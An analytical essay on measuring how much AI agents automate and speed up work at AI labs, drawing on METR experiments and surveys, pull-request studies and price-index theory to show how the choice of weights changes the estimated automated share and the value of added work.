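A METR experiment to measure how much AI speeds up software developers also showed how agents affect the choice of tasks. In data from February to June 2025, METR had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It started the new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. METR planned to estimate the speedup by comparing average completion times for the two groups of tasks.

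By February 2026, METR no longer trusted the result. Its update on the experiment, METR (2026), estimates that AI reduced completion times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. More importantly, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some developers also said that having agents led them to attempt different types of tasks, ones that suited the agents' strengths. METR doesn't report how many.

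The coin toss discourages developers from submitting revived tasks. A developer who submits the 20-hour task is equally likely to spend 20 hours doing it by hand or two hours doing it with AI, so the expected time is 11 hours. If the result is worth six hours of the developer's time, the task is worth doing with AI but not worth submitting. According to METR's survey report, developers in these experiments probably chose tasks as if each would take somewhere between its time without AI and its time with AI.

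The two behaviors can bias a study with a preset task list in opposite directions. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that each take five hours by hand and four with AI, plus two large tasks like the one above.

| Task list | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 40 | 32 | 20% |
| All ten tasks | 80 | 36 | 55% |

If the large tasks are old work that the developer withholds, the study measures a saving of 20% when AI saves 55%. If they are revived tasks that the developer submits, the study measures 55%, but AI saves only 20% on the old work. If they are revived tasks that the developer withholds, the study's 20% is correct for the old work but leaves out the added work.

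METR believes its estimate is likely a lower bound on the effect of AI, mainly because the missing tasks and developers are the ones that would benefit most. This seems right for the work developers do now. It is less clear for their old work, because nobody knows how many of the withheld tasks they would have done by hand. No one can withhold or replace a task in a benchmark made from a lab's past records, but only because it contains no added work.

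In METR's experiment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. The gap in completion rates between tasks done with and without AI could roughly measure how many were worth doing only with AI, though some developers may just have disliked working by hand. Others said that how much documentation or how many tests they wrote for a task depended on whether they could use AI. When a developer adds tests because an agent makes them easy to write, the task gets larger but is still recorded under the same name, and the extra time hides part of the speedup.

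One alternative METR lists is to randomize by developer, so that each person uses AI for all tasks or none. This design could measure added work directly, because participants would choose tasks knowing how much effort they would take. METR warns that the design would have less statistical power and that even more developers might refuse to take part.

### Tests in public code

Tests are the easiest kind of added work to count, since they remain in the code. Most studies use pull requests, proposed changes that other developers can review before they become part of a project. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 pull requests from 391 Java projects. Agents had left detectable traces in 18,375 of them.

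Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size within the same project and found that the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher if an agent had taken part. In a project where 60% of human pull requests change tests, this would mean about 71% of those with agents do. The difference nearly disappears when all the projects are combined, with about 60.1% of pull requests with agent involvement changing test code, compared with 59.4% of the others. Projects differ in how much they test and how much they use agents, so a combined comparison can hide a difference within each project if agents are most common in projects that test little.

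Pull requests with agents added tests more often than human ones but modified and deleted them less often. This is roughly what one would expect if agents had made new tests easier to write. It could also be because developers give agents the self-contained additions and keep the changes that require understanding an old test. Comparing pull requests can't show whether someone would have written the same tests by hand.

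Agents don't always write tests, even when tests are cheap to produce. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor et al., 2026) reports that agents included test changes in only 49.6% of the pull requests in which they changed code. When they changed both, the new tests increased test coverage of the changed code in only 35.9% of cases in Java and 22.5% in Python. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that agents' pull requests have become more likely to contain tests over time. Better agents or stricter instructions could explain this trend, and it is unclear how much of the added testing people would otherwise have skipped.

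Both figures are rates per pull request, so they don't reflect changes in the number of pull requests. Merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when Anthropic's engineering organization adopted Claude Code. If each one contained as many tests as before, new tests per engineer would also have risen by 67%. The number of new tests per developer each month, before and after a project adopts agents, would be a better measure of added work. Ablations and internal tools are harder to count from outside because labs rarely publish them.

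### How well people can judge what they would have done

Every direct estimate of added work depends on people imagining a workplace without agents, and there is good reason to doubt their accuracy. Developers in METR's early-2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, even though they had recently done the tasks themselves.

METR's survey of technical workers also found inconsistencies. METR asked people how long they would have needed without AI to match the value of a month's work, and also what fraction of that value they would have produced in that month without it. METR intended the answers to be roughly reciprocals, but they implied meaningfully different gains. It also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and is confident that both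 overstated their gains.

People may find it easier to judge whether they would have done a task at all without agents than how long it would have taken, at least in clear cases. An engineer who builds a dashboard that was never on anyone's list can be fairly sure that it is new. Extra volume is much harder to recognize, because someone who now writes five tests for each function may not remember that they used to write two, and will probably consider all five normal. If so, staff surveys will count new projects reasonably well but miss much of the growth in tests and repeated experiments.

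It is also unclear which alternative people should imagine. Anthropic's staff had to say what would have happened if Claude had not done the work, and they could have pictured doing it by hand, using another company's model or hiring more engineers. Each alternative gives a different amount of added work. METR recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than individual engineers to estimate productivity gains. Managers may also be better at judging what would have happened without Claude, because they often know which requests the team had already turned down.

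## How the automated share changes when the mix of work changes

Agents can take over a larger share of a lab's work without getting any better at it if the lab does more of the work they can already do. In the table below, the example lab's mix of work changes, but the fraction of each kind of work that agents can do stays the same. The amounts of growth are invented, and all hours are human-equivalent hours.

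| Kind of work | Old mix | New mix | Growth factor (g) | Fraction agents can do (a) | Done by agents, new mix | Left to people, new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core training and serving code | 400 | 400 | 1 | 0.25 | 100 | 300 |
| Ablations | 300 | 600 | 2 | 0.50 | 300 | 300 |
| Tests and tools | 100 | 500 | 5 | 0.80 | 400 | 100 |
| Deciding and reviewing | 200 | 300 | 1.5 | 0.00 | 0 | 300 |
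| Total | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1.8 | | 800 | 1,000 |

Agents do 800 of the 1,800 hours in the new mix, so the automated share is 44.4% with current weights, which are taken from that mix. With historical weights, it is still 33%.

People still work 1,000 hours, the same as before the lab had agents. If the mix had stayed the same, they would have had only 670 hours of work left. The other 330 hours go to the human part of the added work: 150 on ablations, 80 on tests and tools, and 100 on deciding and reviewing. The lab has the same staff and does 80% more work, at least as measured in human-equivalent hours. The 44.4% automated share therefore doesn't mean that the need for staff has fallen by almost half.

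### The covariance rule

The size of the change follows from a short calculation. If a kind of work had weight w and grows by a factor g, its new weight is wg/ḡ, where ḡ is the average growth factor with the old weights (1.8 in the example). The new automated share is therefore

A′ = Σ wᵢgᵢaᵢ / ḡ

Subtracting the old share, A, gives

A′ − A = (Σ wᵢgᵢaᵢ − Aḡ) / ḡ = Cov(a, g) / ḡ

Cov(a, g) is the covariance of a and g under the old weights, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the kinds of work that agents do well tend to grow most. In the example it is 0.8 − 0.33 × 1.8 = 0.206. Dividing this by 1.8, the average of g, gives 0.114, which is the rise in the automated share from 33% to 44.4%.

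If every kind of work doubled, the covariance would be zero and the automated share would stay at 33%. Historical weights understate the share only if the more automatable work grows more, and they overstate it if the less automatable work does. Tests and tools were only a tenth of the old hours, but they account for almost three quarters of the covariance because their growth and score are both far above average.

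There is good reason to expect the covariance to be positive, because skipped work comes back when agents can do it cheaply, and they can't cheaply do work at which they usually fail. But extra experiments push the other way by leaving people with more results to interpret and more decisions to make. Demand for the easiest work may also run out, since a lab whose code is already well tested gains little from more tests. In the example, deciding and reviewing would have to grow to about 924 hours, or 4.6 times the old amount, to bring the share back down to 33%. Growth that large is conceivable in a lab where someone has to read most of what the agents produce.

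The four categories are also too broad to show some of the change. The table assumes that agents do half of the added ablations because they could do half of the old ones. If the lab added these ablations because agents could run them, agents probably do more than half. At the extreme, if agents do all 700 added hours of ablations, tests and tools, they would do 1,030 of the 1,800 hours, or 57%. The covariance rule still holds if the analyst applies it to individual work items instead of broad categories, but growth factors for each type of item are much harder to estimate.

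### Work with no past counterpart

The rule breaks down for work that the lab never did before. Such work has an old weight of zero, so its growth factor would be infinite. It is easier to treat all of it as one block:

A′ = (1 − s)A + s·a_new

Here s is the new work's share of the new total, and a_new is the fraction of the new work that agents do. I use s = 0.16, the rough estimate from Anthropic's staff survey, and a guess of 0.8 for a_new. If the old work continues as before, the example lab's automated share becomes 0.84 × 0.33 + 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.405, or about 40%.

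Both inputs are shaky. The formula needs s in human-equivalent hours, and in the earlier illustration, where Claude sped up added work more than old work, that came to 39% instead of 16%. This would raise the lab's automated share to 51%. As for a_new, the formula can be rearranged to

A′ − A = s(a_new − A)

so new work raises the share only if agents do a larger fraction of it than they do of the old work. If the new work were mostly supervision and agents did 20% of it, the lab's share would fall to 31%.

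The same formula works for added work of familiar kinds, as long as the lab keeps doing all of its old work. In the table, 800 of the 1,800 hours are added, and agents do 470 of those 800. Putting s = 0.444 and a_new = 0.5875 into the formula gives 44.4% again. This helps an analyst who can roughly estimate the total amount of new work but not how much each kind has grown.

### The same problem in price statistics

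Economists who measure inflation have dealt with this problem since the nineteenth century. A price index compares the cost of a basket of goods at two dates, and the result depends on which date's purchases make up the basket. A Laspeyres index uses the quantities people bought at the earlier date, while a Paasche index uses those from the later date.

The US Senate Finance Committee appointed the Boskin Commission to examine the Consumer Price Index (CPI), the country's main measure of inflation. The commission's report, *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), gives the example of a shopper who buys a pound each of beef and chicken when both cost $1 a pound. Later beef costs $1.60 and chicken $0.80, and the shopper buys 0.8 pounds of beef and two pounds of chicken. The old basket has gone from $2.00 to $2.40, so the Laspeyres index rises 20%. The new basket costs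 $2.88 and would have cost $2.80 at the old prices, so the Paasche index rises only 3%.

The lab's figures fit the same scheme exactly if price is replaced by the human time that an hour's worth of work still takes. That time is 1 hour for every kind of work without agents and 1 − a hours with them, which is 0.75 for core code and 0.2 for tests and tools. The old basket of 1,000 hours now takes people 670 hours, so the Laspeyres index is 0.67. The new basket of 1,800 hours takes them 1,000 hours, so the Paasche index is 0.556. Subtracting each index from 1 gives automated shares of 33% and 44.4%.

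*Consumer Price Index Theory* (Diewert 2021) attributes the covariance rule to the statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, who published it in 1923. Under this rule, the Paasche index minus the Laspeyres index equals the covariance between price changes and quantity changes, divided by an index of overall quantity growth, which for the lab is ḡ. *Covariances and relationships between price indices* (von der Lippe 2012) generalizes the rule to other pairs of indexes.

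For consumer goods, the covariance between price and quantity changes is usually negative, because people buy more of what has become relatively cheap. A Laspeyres index therefore tends to show more inflation than a Paasche index, and the gap tends to widen over time. For the same reason, historical weights would understate a lab's automated share if the lab expands the kinds of work where the human time needed has fallen most.

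Diewert considers the two indexes equally plausible, but a statistical agency has to publish one number. A common compromise is the Fisher index, the square root of their product. It is 1.11 for the beef and chicken. For the lab it is √(0.67 × 0.556) = 0.61, which corresponds to an automated share of 39%. One advantage of the Fisher index is that measuring backward in time gives exactly the reciprocal of measuring forward, which is not true of either index it combines. The 39% is a reasonable summary of how much less human time the work takes, averaged evenly over the two mixes. It doesn't describe well who does what, because the lab has never had a year in which agents could do 39% of its work.

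### Updating the basket every year

A chained index compares each year with the year before, using recent weights, and multiplies the results together, so the statistician doesn't have to choose between two distant dates. The choice between old and new weights matters less at each step because neighboring years are usually more alike than distant ones. Chaining also handles turnover better. According to the IMF's *Chain drift problem and multilateral indices*, an index with a fixed base quickly becomes unrepresentative when many products enter and leave the market.

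However, chaining can produce badly distorted results when prices and quantities fluctuate. Suppose a small team does 100 hours of testing and 100 hours of planning. It gains an agent that can do 80% of the testing, and expands testing to 500 human-equivalent hours. A month later it loses the agent and cuts testing back to 100 hours. When the team gains the agent, the human time needed for the original basket falls from 200 hours to 120, so the index falls from 1 to 0.6. When it loses the agent, the human time needed for the expanded basket rises from 200 hours to 600, so the index triples. The chained Laspeyres index ends at 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so work appears to take 80% more human time than at the start, even though the team has returned to its original tasks and methods.

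Statisticians call this chain drift. A chained Fisher index returns to 1 in this example, but it can drift over longer sequences. Diewert advises against chaining noisy monthly or quarterly data. The mix of work at AI labs probably swings with the release schedule, and a security restriction can temporarily keep researchers from using the best model, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026, so annual links would be safer than monthly ones.

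### New goods

None of these indexes deals well with something that nobody could buy at the earlier date, which is why economists use reservation prices. Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, estimated that the reservation price of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills introduced in 1989, was about twice the actual price, even though shoppers could already buy several similar cereals. Hausman calculated from this that the CPI for cereal might be about 25% too high because it ignored the benefit of new brands, or 20% after allowing for a company's ability to raise the prices of its other brands when it introduces a new one.

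The tools and checks that agents add to a lab's work could matter in total even if each one is small, as new brands did in the cereal market. Companies launched about 190 new cereal brands between 1980 and 1992. More than half had disappeared by the end of the period, and only two reached a market share above 1%. Yet brands less than ten years old made up about a quarter of all the cereal people ate, so an analyst who left out each new brand as too small to matter would have missed a quarter of the market.

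Including new goods at their current quantities creates the opposite problem. Cunningham (2026) imagines a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99% (*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*). People spend almost nothing on gold beforehand, so the benefit is negligible under the old weights. Afterward they might spend 1% of their income on things made of gold. Those things would have cost their entire income at the old price, so under the new weights the invention seems to have doubled their wealth. Nobody would have bought so much gold at the old price, so the second figure is just as misleading.

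Human-equivalent hours have the same defect, because they value a revived task at the labor cost the lab had refused to pay. In the example, the 400 added hours of tests and tools raise the automated share as much as 400 hours of work that the lab would have paid engineers to do.

In one of Cunningham's less extreme cases, AI makes someone five times as fast at tasks that take 10% of their time. How much their output rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. With an elasticity of 2, output rises by 40% if the 10% was measured before they had AI, but by only 8.7% if it was measured afterward. In the second case, the tasks took only 2% of their time before AI, and that share grew because AI made the tasks faster. If a time share is reported without saying when it was measured, the estimated gain can therefore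 be off by a factor of more than four.

### How large the errors were in the CPI

The Boskin Commission's best estimate was that the CPI overstated the yearly rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points in total, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. An error of 1.1 points a year compounds to about 14% over a dozen years.

| Source of error | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Shoppers switching between groups of goods, such as beef and chicken | 0.15 |
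| Shoppers switching within a group, such as between varieties of apple | 0.25 |
| New products and changes in quality | 0.60 |
| Shoppers moving to cheaper stores | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.10 |

Switching between groups, the equivalent of the change in the lab's table, caused only about a seventh of the error. Switching within groups caused more, and new products and quality changes caused over half. The proportions may be quite different in an AI lab, but they are a reason not to assume that updating the weights of four broad kinds of work solves the problem.

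The CPI's delay in adding new products made the error worse. The price of video recorders fell from about $1,000 in the late 1970s to $200 by the mid-1980s, but the CPI didn't include them until many years after they went on sale. A product's price often falls fastest when it is new, so an index that adds it late misses much of the fall. A lab that revises its list of work only every few years could likewise miss the period when agents take over a new kind of work.

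Estimates of the error also go out of date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the CPI, changed its methods after the commission reported. The GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, then asked the commission's five former members how much of their estimated 1.1-point error remained, and published their answers in *CPI Bias*.

### Where the comparison with prices fails

The amount shoppers spend on beef is some evidence of what it is worth to them. Work inside a lab has no market price, because the lab pays salaries and computing bills but nobody buys an ablation. When a lab skips an ablation, the cost of running it by hand is only an upper limit on its value.

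Growth is also weaker evidence of value here than in a market. The commission reasoned that if a new model of a product costs more than the old one and still gains market share, buyers must think the improvement is worth more than the extra cost. A fivefold increase in testing doesn't support the same conclusion, because engineers may want the tests, or the agent may add them by default and nobody has stopped it. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) similarly treats the time saved on tasks people do with AI as a soft upper bound on their real gain, partly because they sometimes do tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

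A more basic difference is that price statisticians know what they are trying to approximate. The commission could speak of bias because it compared the CPI with a cost-of-living index, which measures the change in the minimum spending needed to keep a person equally well off. The equivalent for a lab would be the minimum human time needed to make the same research progress, but nobody has a good measure of research progress, so it isn't quite right to call the 33% a biased estimate of a true share.

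### The case for a fixed basket

Updated weights have a serious weakness as a measure of progress. The example lab's share rose from 33% one year to 44.4% the next, even though its agents did not improve. Someone who saw only those two published figures would probably conclude that the agents had improved.

A lab could even produce such a rise on purpose. Starting from the old mix, it could bring its automated share to 50% with the same agents by adding only about 570 human-equivalent hours of tests and tools. This might cost very little at agent prices, and the share would rise even if nobody used the tests.

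The automated share can also fall while agents become more useful. Suppose that over a year agents go from doing 25% of core code work to 35%, while deciding and reviewing grows from 200 hours to 400 because there is more to check. Agents now do 370 of 1,200 hours, so their share of the total falls from 33% to 31%.

A fixed basket avoids both mistakes. The lab runs each new agent on the same work items, with the same weights. The result stays at 33% in the first two cases and rises to 37% in the third, so it changes only when the agents' performance changes. The basket doesn't have to keep resembling the lab's work to measure that.

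Fixed baskets also have practical advantages, which is why statisticians still use them despite their known faults. Diewert notes that they are easy to explain to the public, and that a Laspeyres index needs current prices but no data on current purchases. A Paasche index can't be calculated until new purchase data are available. Similarly, a lab with a fixed basket can score a new model as soon as it is available, without finding out how everyone's work has changed since the last model. Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper* describes an official index that still uses a fixed basket to combine its main categories.

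Constant weights also keep a long series consistent. Ideally, a comparison of 2026 with 2028 would give the same answer whether we compare the two years directly or go through 2027. Diewert cites a proof that, under fairly weak conditions, the only price indexes that always pass this test are geometric averages whose weights never change. He doesn't recommend them for a CPI, because their weights don't depend on how much people buy. But someone who mainly wants to know whether agents are improving may accept that drawback.

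A fixed basket gradually matches the current mix of work less and less. Improvement on work outside the basket doesn't change the score, however important that work has become, and improvement on work that has grown changes it too little. If agents improved by ten points on tests and tools, the example lab's share would rise by one point with historical weights and by almost three with current ones. Joseph Lowe, who described the fixed-basket method in detail in 1823, suggested changing the basket every five years. Five years would be much too long for AI research, where agents can go from failing most of a benchmark to saturating it in little more than a year.

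### Matching the weights to the question

Diewert's chapter opens with an 1888 remark by the economist Francis Edgeworth: "There are as many kinds of average as there are purposes". People often disagree about the automated share because they use different weights to answer different questions, and both sides can be right.

| Weights | Question they answer | Example lab |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | How much of the work people did in the past could agents have done? | 33% |
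| Current, in human-equivalent hours | How much of the work the lab does now is done by agents? | 44.4% |
| Fixed basket, scored at both dates | Have agents become better at a given set of work? | 33% both times |
| Old and new mixes combined (Fisher) | How much less human time does work take, giving both mixes equal importance? | 39% |

Someone deciding where better agents would save staff the most time should weight tasks by how much time humans currently spend on them, while measuring how much agents contribute to the lab's results requires weighting tasks by their value. Forecasting next year's automated share is harder because it requires knowing next year's mix of work, which past and present hours don't provide.

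## How much the added work is worth

The 44.4% automated share includes the example lab's new tests, weighted at a labor cost the lab had refused to pay. That refusal is evidence that the tests were worth less to the lab than that cost, which limits how much weight they should get.

### A ceiling and a floor

If a sensible lab skipped a task, its value after compute costs must have been less than the cost of the labor. A revived task is therefore worth less per human-equivalent hour than the price of a human hour. For example, the $700 ablation needs a $400 training run, which leaves $300 for nine hours of work, or about $33 an hour, compared with $100 an hour for an engineer.

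The agent's cost, including checking and failed attempts, sets a floor on the work's value in the same way. Suppose a human hour costs $150 and agents can do the same amount of work for $30. Each human-equivalent hour of revived work is then worth between $30 and $150, or $90 on average if the values are spread evenly over that range. At that average, the example lab's 400 added hours of tests and tools are worth $36,000. Counting them at human cost gives $60,000, which is two thirds too high, and counting them at agent cost gives $12,000, which is only a third of their value.

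The even spread is only a convenient assumption, and most labs probably have more minor ideas than good ones. Suppose instead that the amount of work a lab wants is inversely proportional to its cost, so a fivefold fall in cost leads to five times as much work. Tests and tools grew by this factor in the example. If the lab wants c/t hours at a cost of t dollars an hour, the average value of an added hour is

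c ln(150/30) / (c/30 − c/150) ≈ $60

Cunningham and Whitfill describe the limits with a demand curve, which plots how much of a task someone would do at each cost. The benefit of a fall in cost is the area under the curve between the new cost and the old one. Multiplying the saving per task by the old number of tasks underestimates the benefit, because it leaves out the added tasks. Using the new number overestimates it, because that values each added task at its full old cost. This overestimate can be off by an arbitrarily large factor for "Cadillac tasks", which people almost never did before AI but now do in large quantities because the cost has fallen. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks are common, and that they partly explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

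*Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* prices a student project at what it would have cost to hire professionals. The project team first estimated that professionals would have cost 19.4 times as much as the project did, then cut the ratio to 9.9, partly because its salary figures had been about 85% above local rates. The corrected estimate is $3,005 of professional labor against an actual cost of $304. But the software was worth $3,005 only if someone would have paid that much for it, which can't be determined from cost records.

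### Value weights for the example lab

A value weight measures work by what it contributes instead of the hours it takes. If each hour of the lab's old work counts as 1, an added hour counts as 0.4 for ablations and 0.2 for tests and tools, or $60 and $30 at $150 an hour. An added hour of deciding and reviewing counts as 1, because people still do it at the full human price. The 0.2 weight is set at the agent's cost, but it may not be too low for internal tools, since Kwa suggests that the barely useful code people write with AI could be 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code.

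| Kind of work | Old hours | Added hours | Value of an added hour | Total value | Fraction agents can do | Done by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core training and serving code | 400 | 0 | – | 400 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Ablations | 300 | 300 | 0.4 | 420 | 0.50 | 210 |
| Tests and tools | 100 | 400 | 0.2 | 180 | 0.80 | 144 |
| Deciding and reviewing | 200 | 100 | 1 | 300 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | | 1,300 | | 454 |

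Agents produce 454 of the 1,300 units of value, so the automated share is 34.9%, close to the historical 33%. Most of the earlier rise disappears because the 800 added hours are worth only as much as 300 of the original hours, and a third of that value comes from deciding and reviewing, which agents don't do.

The result is sensitive to the weights. If ablations, tests and tools were all worth $90 an hour, a weight of 0.6, the share would be 40.3%. If the added tests and tools were worth nothing, it would be 32%. The old work may also deserve a weight above 1, since the lab paid people to do it and it was therefore worth at least the human price. Doubling its weight would lower the share to 34.1%.

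The 34.9% figure may be too low. In the new mix, people work 1,000 hours and the lab gets 1,300 units of value. With the same agents, they could have finished all the old work in 670 hours. If they had spent the other 330 hours on further work at its normal value, the lab would have had 1,330 units, slightly more than it gets from the new mix. The shortfall comes from the ablations. People do half of each one, so the 300 added hours take 150 hours of their time and produce only 120 units of value.

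A lab that used its time well would add these ablations only if agents could do more of them. If agents did all of the added ablations, tests and tools, the automated share would be 40.8% with the same value weights, compared with 57% in human-equivalent hours. Whether the 100 extra hours of deciding and reviewing should count as value is also debatable. If people spend those hours checking the added work, they are an input to that work, and leaving them out raises the automated share from the original 34.9% to 37.8%. For this lab, a share between 35% and 41% seems reasonable.

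### When skipped work is worth more than the human price

The ceiling on the added work's value depends on the lab's estimate when it skipped the work, so it can fail if that estimate was wrong. Suppose a lab passed over twenty ten-hour ablations because each seemed to be worth $50 an hour after compute costs. Nineteen were worth exactly that, but the last would have exposed a flaw in the training method and was worth $3,000 an hour. The average is almost $200 an hour, so if engineers cost $150 an hour, the lab should have paid them to run all twenty.

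One valuable result doesn't prove that the lab underestimated the work, because labs expect a few experiments to be valuable enough to justify the rest. The ceiling is too low only if the lab underestimated the tasks as a group. This probably happens to some extent, since underestimating a task is one reason to skip it. The bias is weaker for tasks that looked almost worth doing, and the lab may even have overestimated those as a group, because some were poor ideas that it had overrated.

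The value of tests that prevent rare but serious failures is especially easy to misjudge. Suppose an engineer would need ten hours to write a set of tests, at a cost of $1,500, and over the next year the tests could prevent a failure that would cost $1 million. If the chance of that failure is one in 1,000, the tests are worth $1,000 and the lab is right not to pay an engineer to write them. If the chance is one in 200, they are worth $5,000, or $500 an hour. The lab can't learn which is true from its own history, because even at the higher rate there is a 95% chance that ten years would pass without the failure. An analyst should estimate the value of these tests from the possible damage, and shouldn't infer much from nobody having written them. This only applies to tests that would catch the failure, and many of the tests agents add to public code don't increase coverage of the code the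 agents changed.

Experiments can also be worth more together than separately. A lab might need thirty small training runs to see how a method's benefit changes with model size, but learn almost nothing from any single run. Setting up the runs by hand, at ten hours each and $150 an hour, would cost $45,000. If the finished series is worth $40,000 after compute, that is $133 an hour, so the $150 ceiling holds for the series as a whole, even though each run valued by itself would be worth close to zero. If the series is worth $60,000, or $200 an hour, the lab should have had people do it. It might still have skipped the series because nobody had thought of the runs as one project, or because its engineers had even better uses for the 300 hours. If the engineers had better uses, an hour of their time was worth more than $150, and the ceiling should be raised to match.

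The human price is also a poor measure of the value of work that people couldn't have delivered in time. An overnight analysis used to decide whether to continue a training run may be very valuable, but the same analysis is worth nothing two weeks later.

The lower bound on the added work's value is less certain than the upper bound, because even cheap work can be worth less than it costs. Kwa points out that researchers may produce code with no research value because coding with AI is fun, and agents sometimes add tests nobody requested.

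### Asking people about value instead of speed

Surveys can ask directly how much AI has increased the value of people's work. METR (2026) uses "uplift" for the factor by which AI raises productivity, and *Task Substitution and Uplift* defines three versions. Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer people's pre-AI work takes without AI than with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work they choose once they have AI. Uplift in value compares what their work is worth with and without AI. If people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value, then under some simplifying assumptions

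uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, which take an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer, still splitting the day evenly, now writes eight pull requests and four documents. The old work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. If the value of the day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by 41%.

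The gaps between the three uplift measures widen as AI gets faster. If AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one, the uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. For the example lab, the uplift is 1,000/670, or 1.49 times, on old tasks and 1,800/1,000, or 1.8 times, on new tasks. METR warns that the order of the measures can reverse in practice, because people don't always choose their tasks this way.

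METR tested the difference between speed and value in its survey of technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026. After removing ten responses with many inconsistencies, it had 349 respondents, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. One question asked how much faster AI made their work. Three others asked in different ways about the value of that work, meaning what the respondent, their team or its leadership would find valuable.

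The median reported gain was 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in value, depending on the question. METR had expected such a gap because AI lets people do quick but unimportant jobs, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that doesn't need one.

These medians give a rough estimate of the extra work's value. Suppose a typical respondent still does a month's worth of their old work each month, plus extra work that would have taken two more months without AI. If the total value is 1.4 times what it was before, the extra work is worth 0.4 of an ordinary month, or 0.2 for each of the two extra months. If the total value has doubled, the figure is 0.5 for each extra month. The example lab's weights of 0.2 and 0.4 are both within this range. But the calculation combines medians from different questions, and some of the extra work may be more of the old kind.

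The sample is a weak basis for conclusions about AI labs. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while a much higher share of its own staff and their contacts did. METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew that developers in an earlier METR experiment had overestimated AI's benefits, which may have made their answers more realistic or may have led them to overcorrect.

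METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median answer was 29% of their salary for a month's access. This is consistent with a sizable gain in value, but METR considers the evidence weak. Some people offered more than their entire estimated salary, and employers get most of the benefit when employees get more done.

### More code and more releases

Records of finished work avoid the problem of asking people to imagine life without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise. This is some evidence that the additional code worked, but weaker evidence that anyone needed it, because people seldom revert harmless code and the company had set a target for quantity.

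Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If both percentages applied to the same developers, each extra unit of activity would have produced about a sixth as many releases as an ordinary one (0.3/1.8). That is slightly below the weight of 0.2 for tests and tools. This comparison counts all releases equally, although AI may have made some of them larger or better. Slow review could also have delayed useful code, so activity that had not yet led to a release may still have been valuable.

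AI labs face the same gap between activity and results. OpenAI expects that overall research progress probably won't keep up with its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

Kwa uses an economic model to convert Anthropic's eightfold increase in code into a gain for researchers. In the simplest version, research output is the amount of code raised to the power β, multiplied by the amount of other work raised to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5. If other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies research output by

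8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The model already assumes that additional code becomes less valuable as researchers produce more of it. Kwa then lets AI speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, which lowers the estimated gain to 2.3–2.7 times under most plausible assumptions. Correcting for the fact that AI writes longer code lowers it further, to 1.8–2.1 times. The model could still overestimate the gain if researchers write a lot of barely useful code for reasons it doesn't include.

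Kwa also calculates a minimum value for such code from the time people spend on it. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on these tasks. If someone sensibly spends an hour on a job that would have taken 25 hours by hand, the result should be worth at least an hour of their ordinary work, so each human-equivalent hour is worth at least 0.04 of an ordinary one.

### The argument over low-value code

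Some of the clearest disagreement about the value of added work began in 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "absolutely true" that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, then qualified this by saying "on many teams". In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published that October, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the figure for merged code across the company was more like 50%.

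Greenblatt also argued that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive. AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code, which increases AI's share of the total but adds little to output. Employees might also use AI heavily to learn how to work with it or to test their company's own product.

Suppose engineers still write 100 lines of code by hand and AI adds another 900, so AI writes 90% of the code. If each AI line is worth as much as a human one, output has risen tenfold. If each is worth a tenth as much, the total is worth 190 human-written lines, so output has not quite doubled.

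A commenter on Redwood's blog objected that if the 90% refers to code that engineers commit to the company's shared projects, the quality of that code would have to have dropped a lot. The commenter argued that developers at good organizations remain responsible for what they submit, and would be surprised if the gain were less than about fourfold. In the calculation above, a gain of at least fourfold requires each AI line to be worth at least a third of a human one.

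The objection is right that careful review should keep out bad code, but well-written code can still matter little. An example is a well-made web page for viewing experiments that people could already read about in a log. Greenblatt explicitly decided to count such pages if employees might otherwise have built a few of them.

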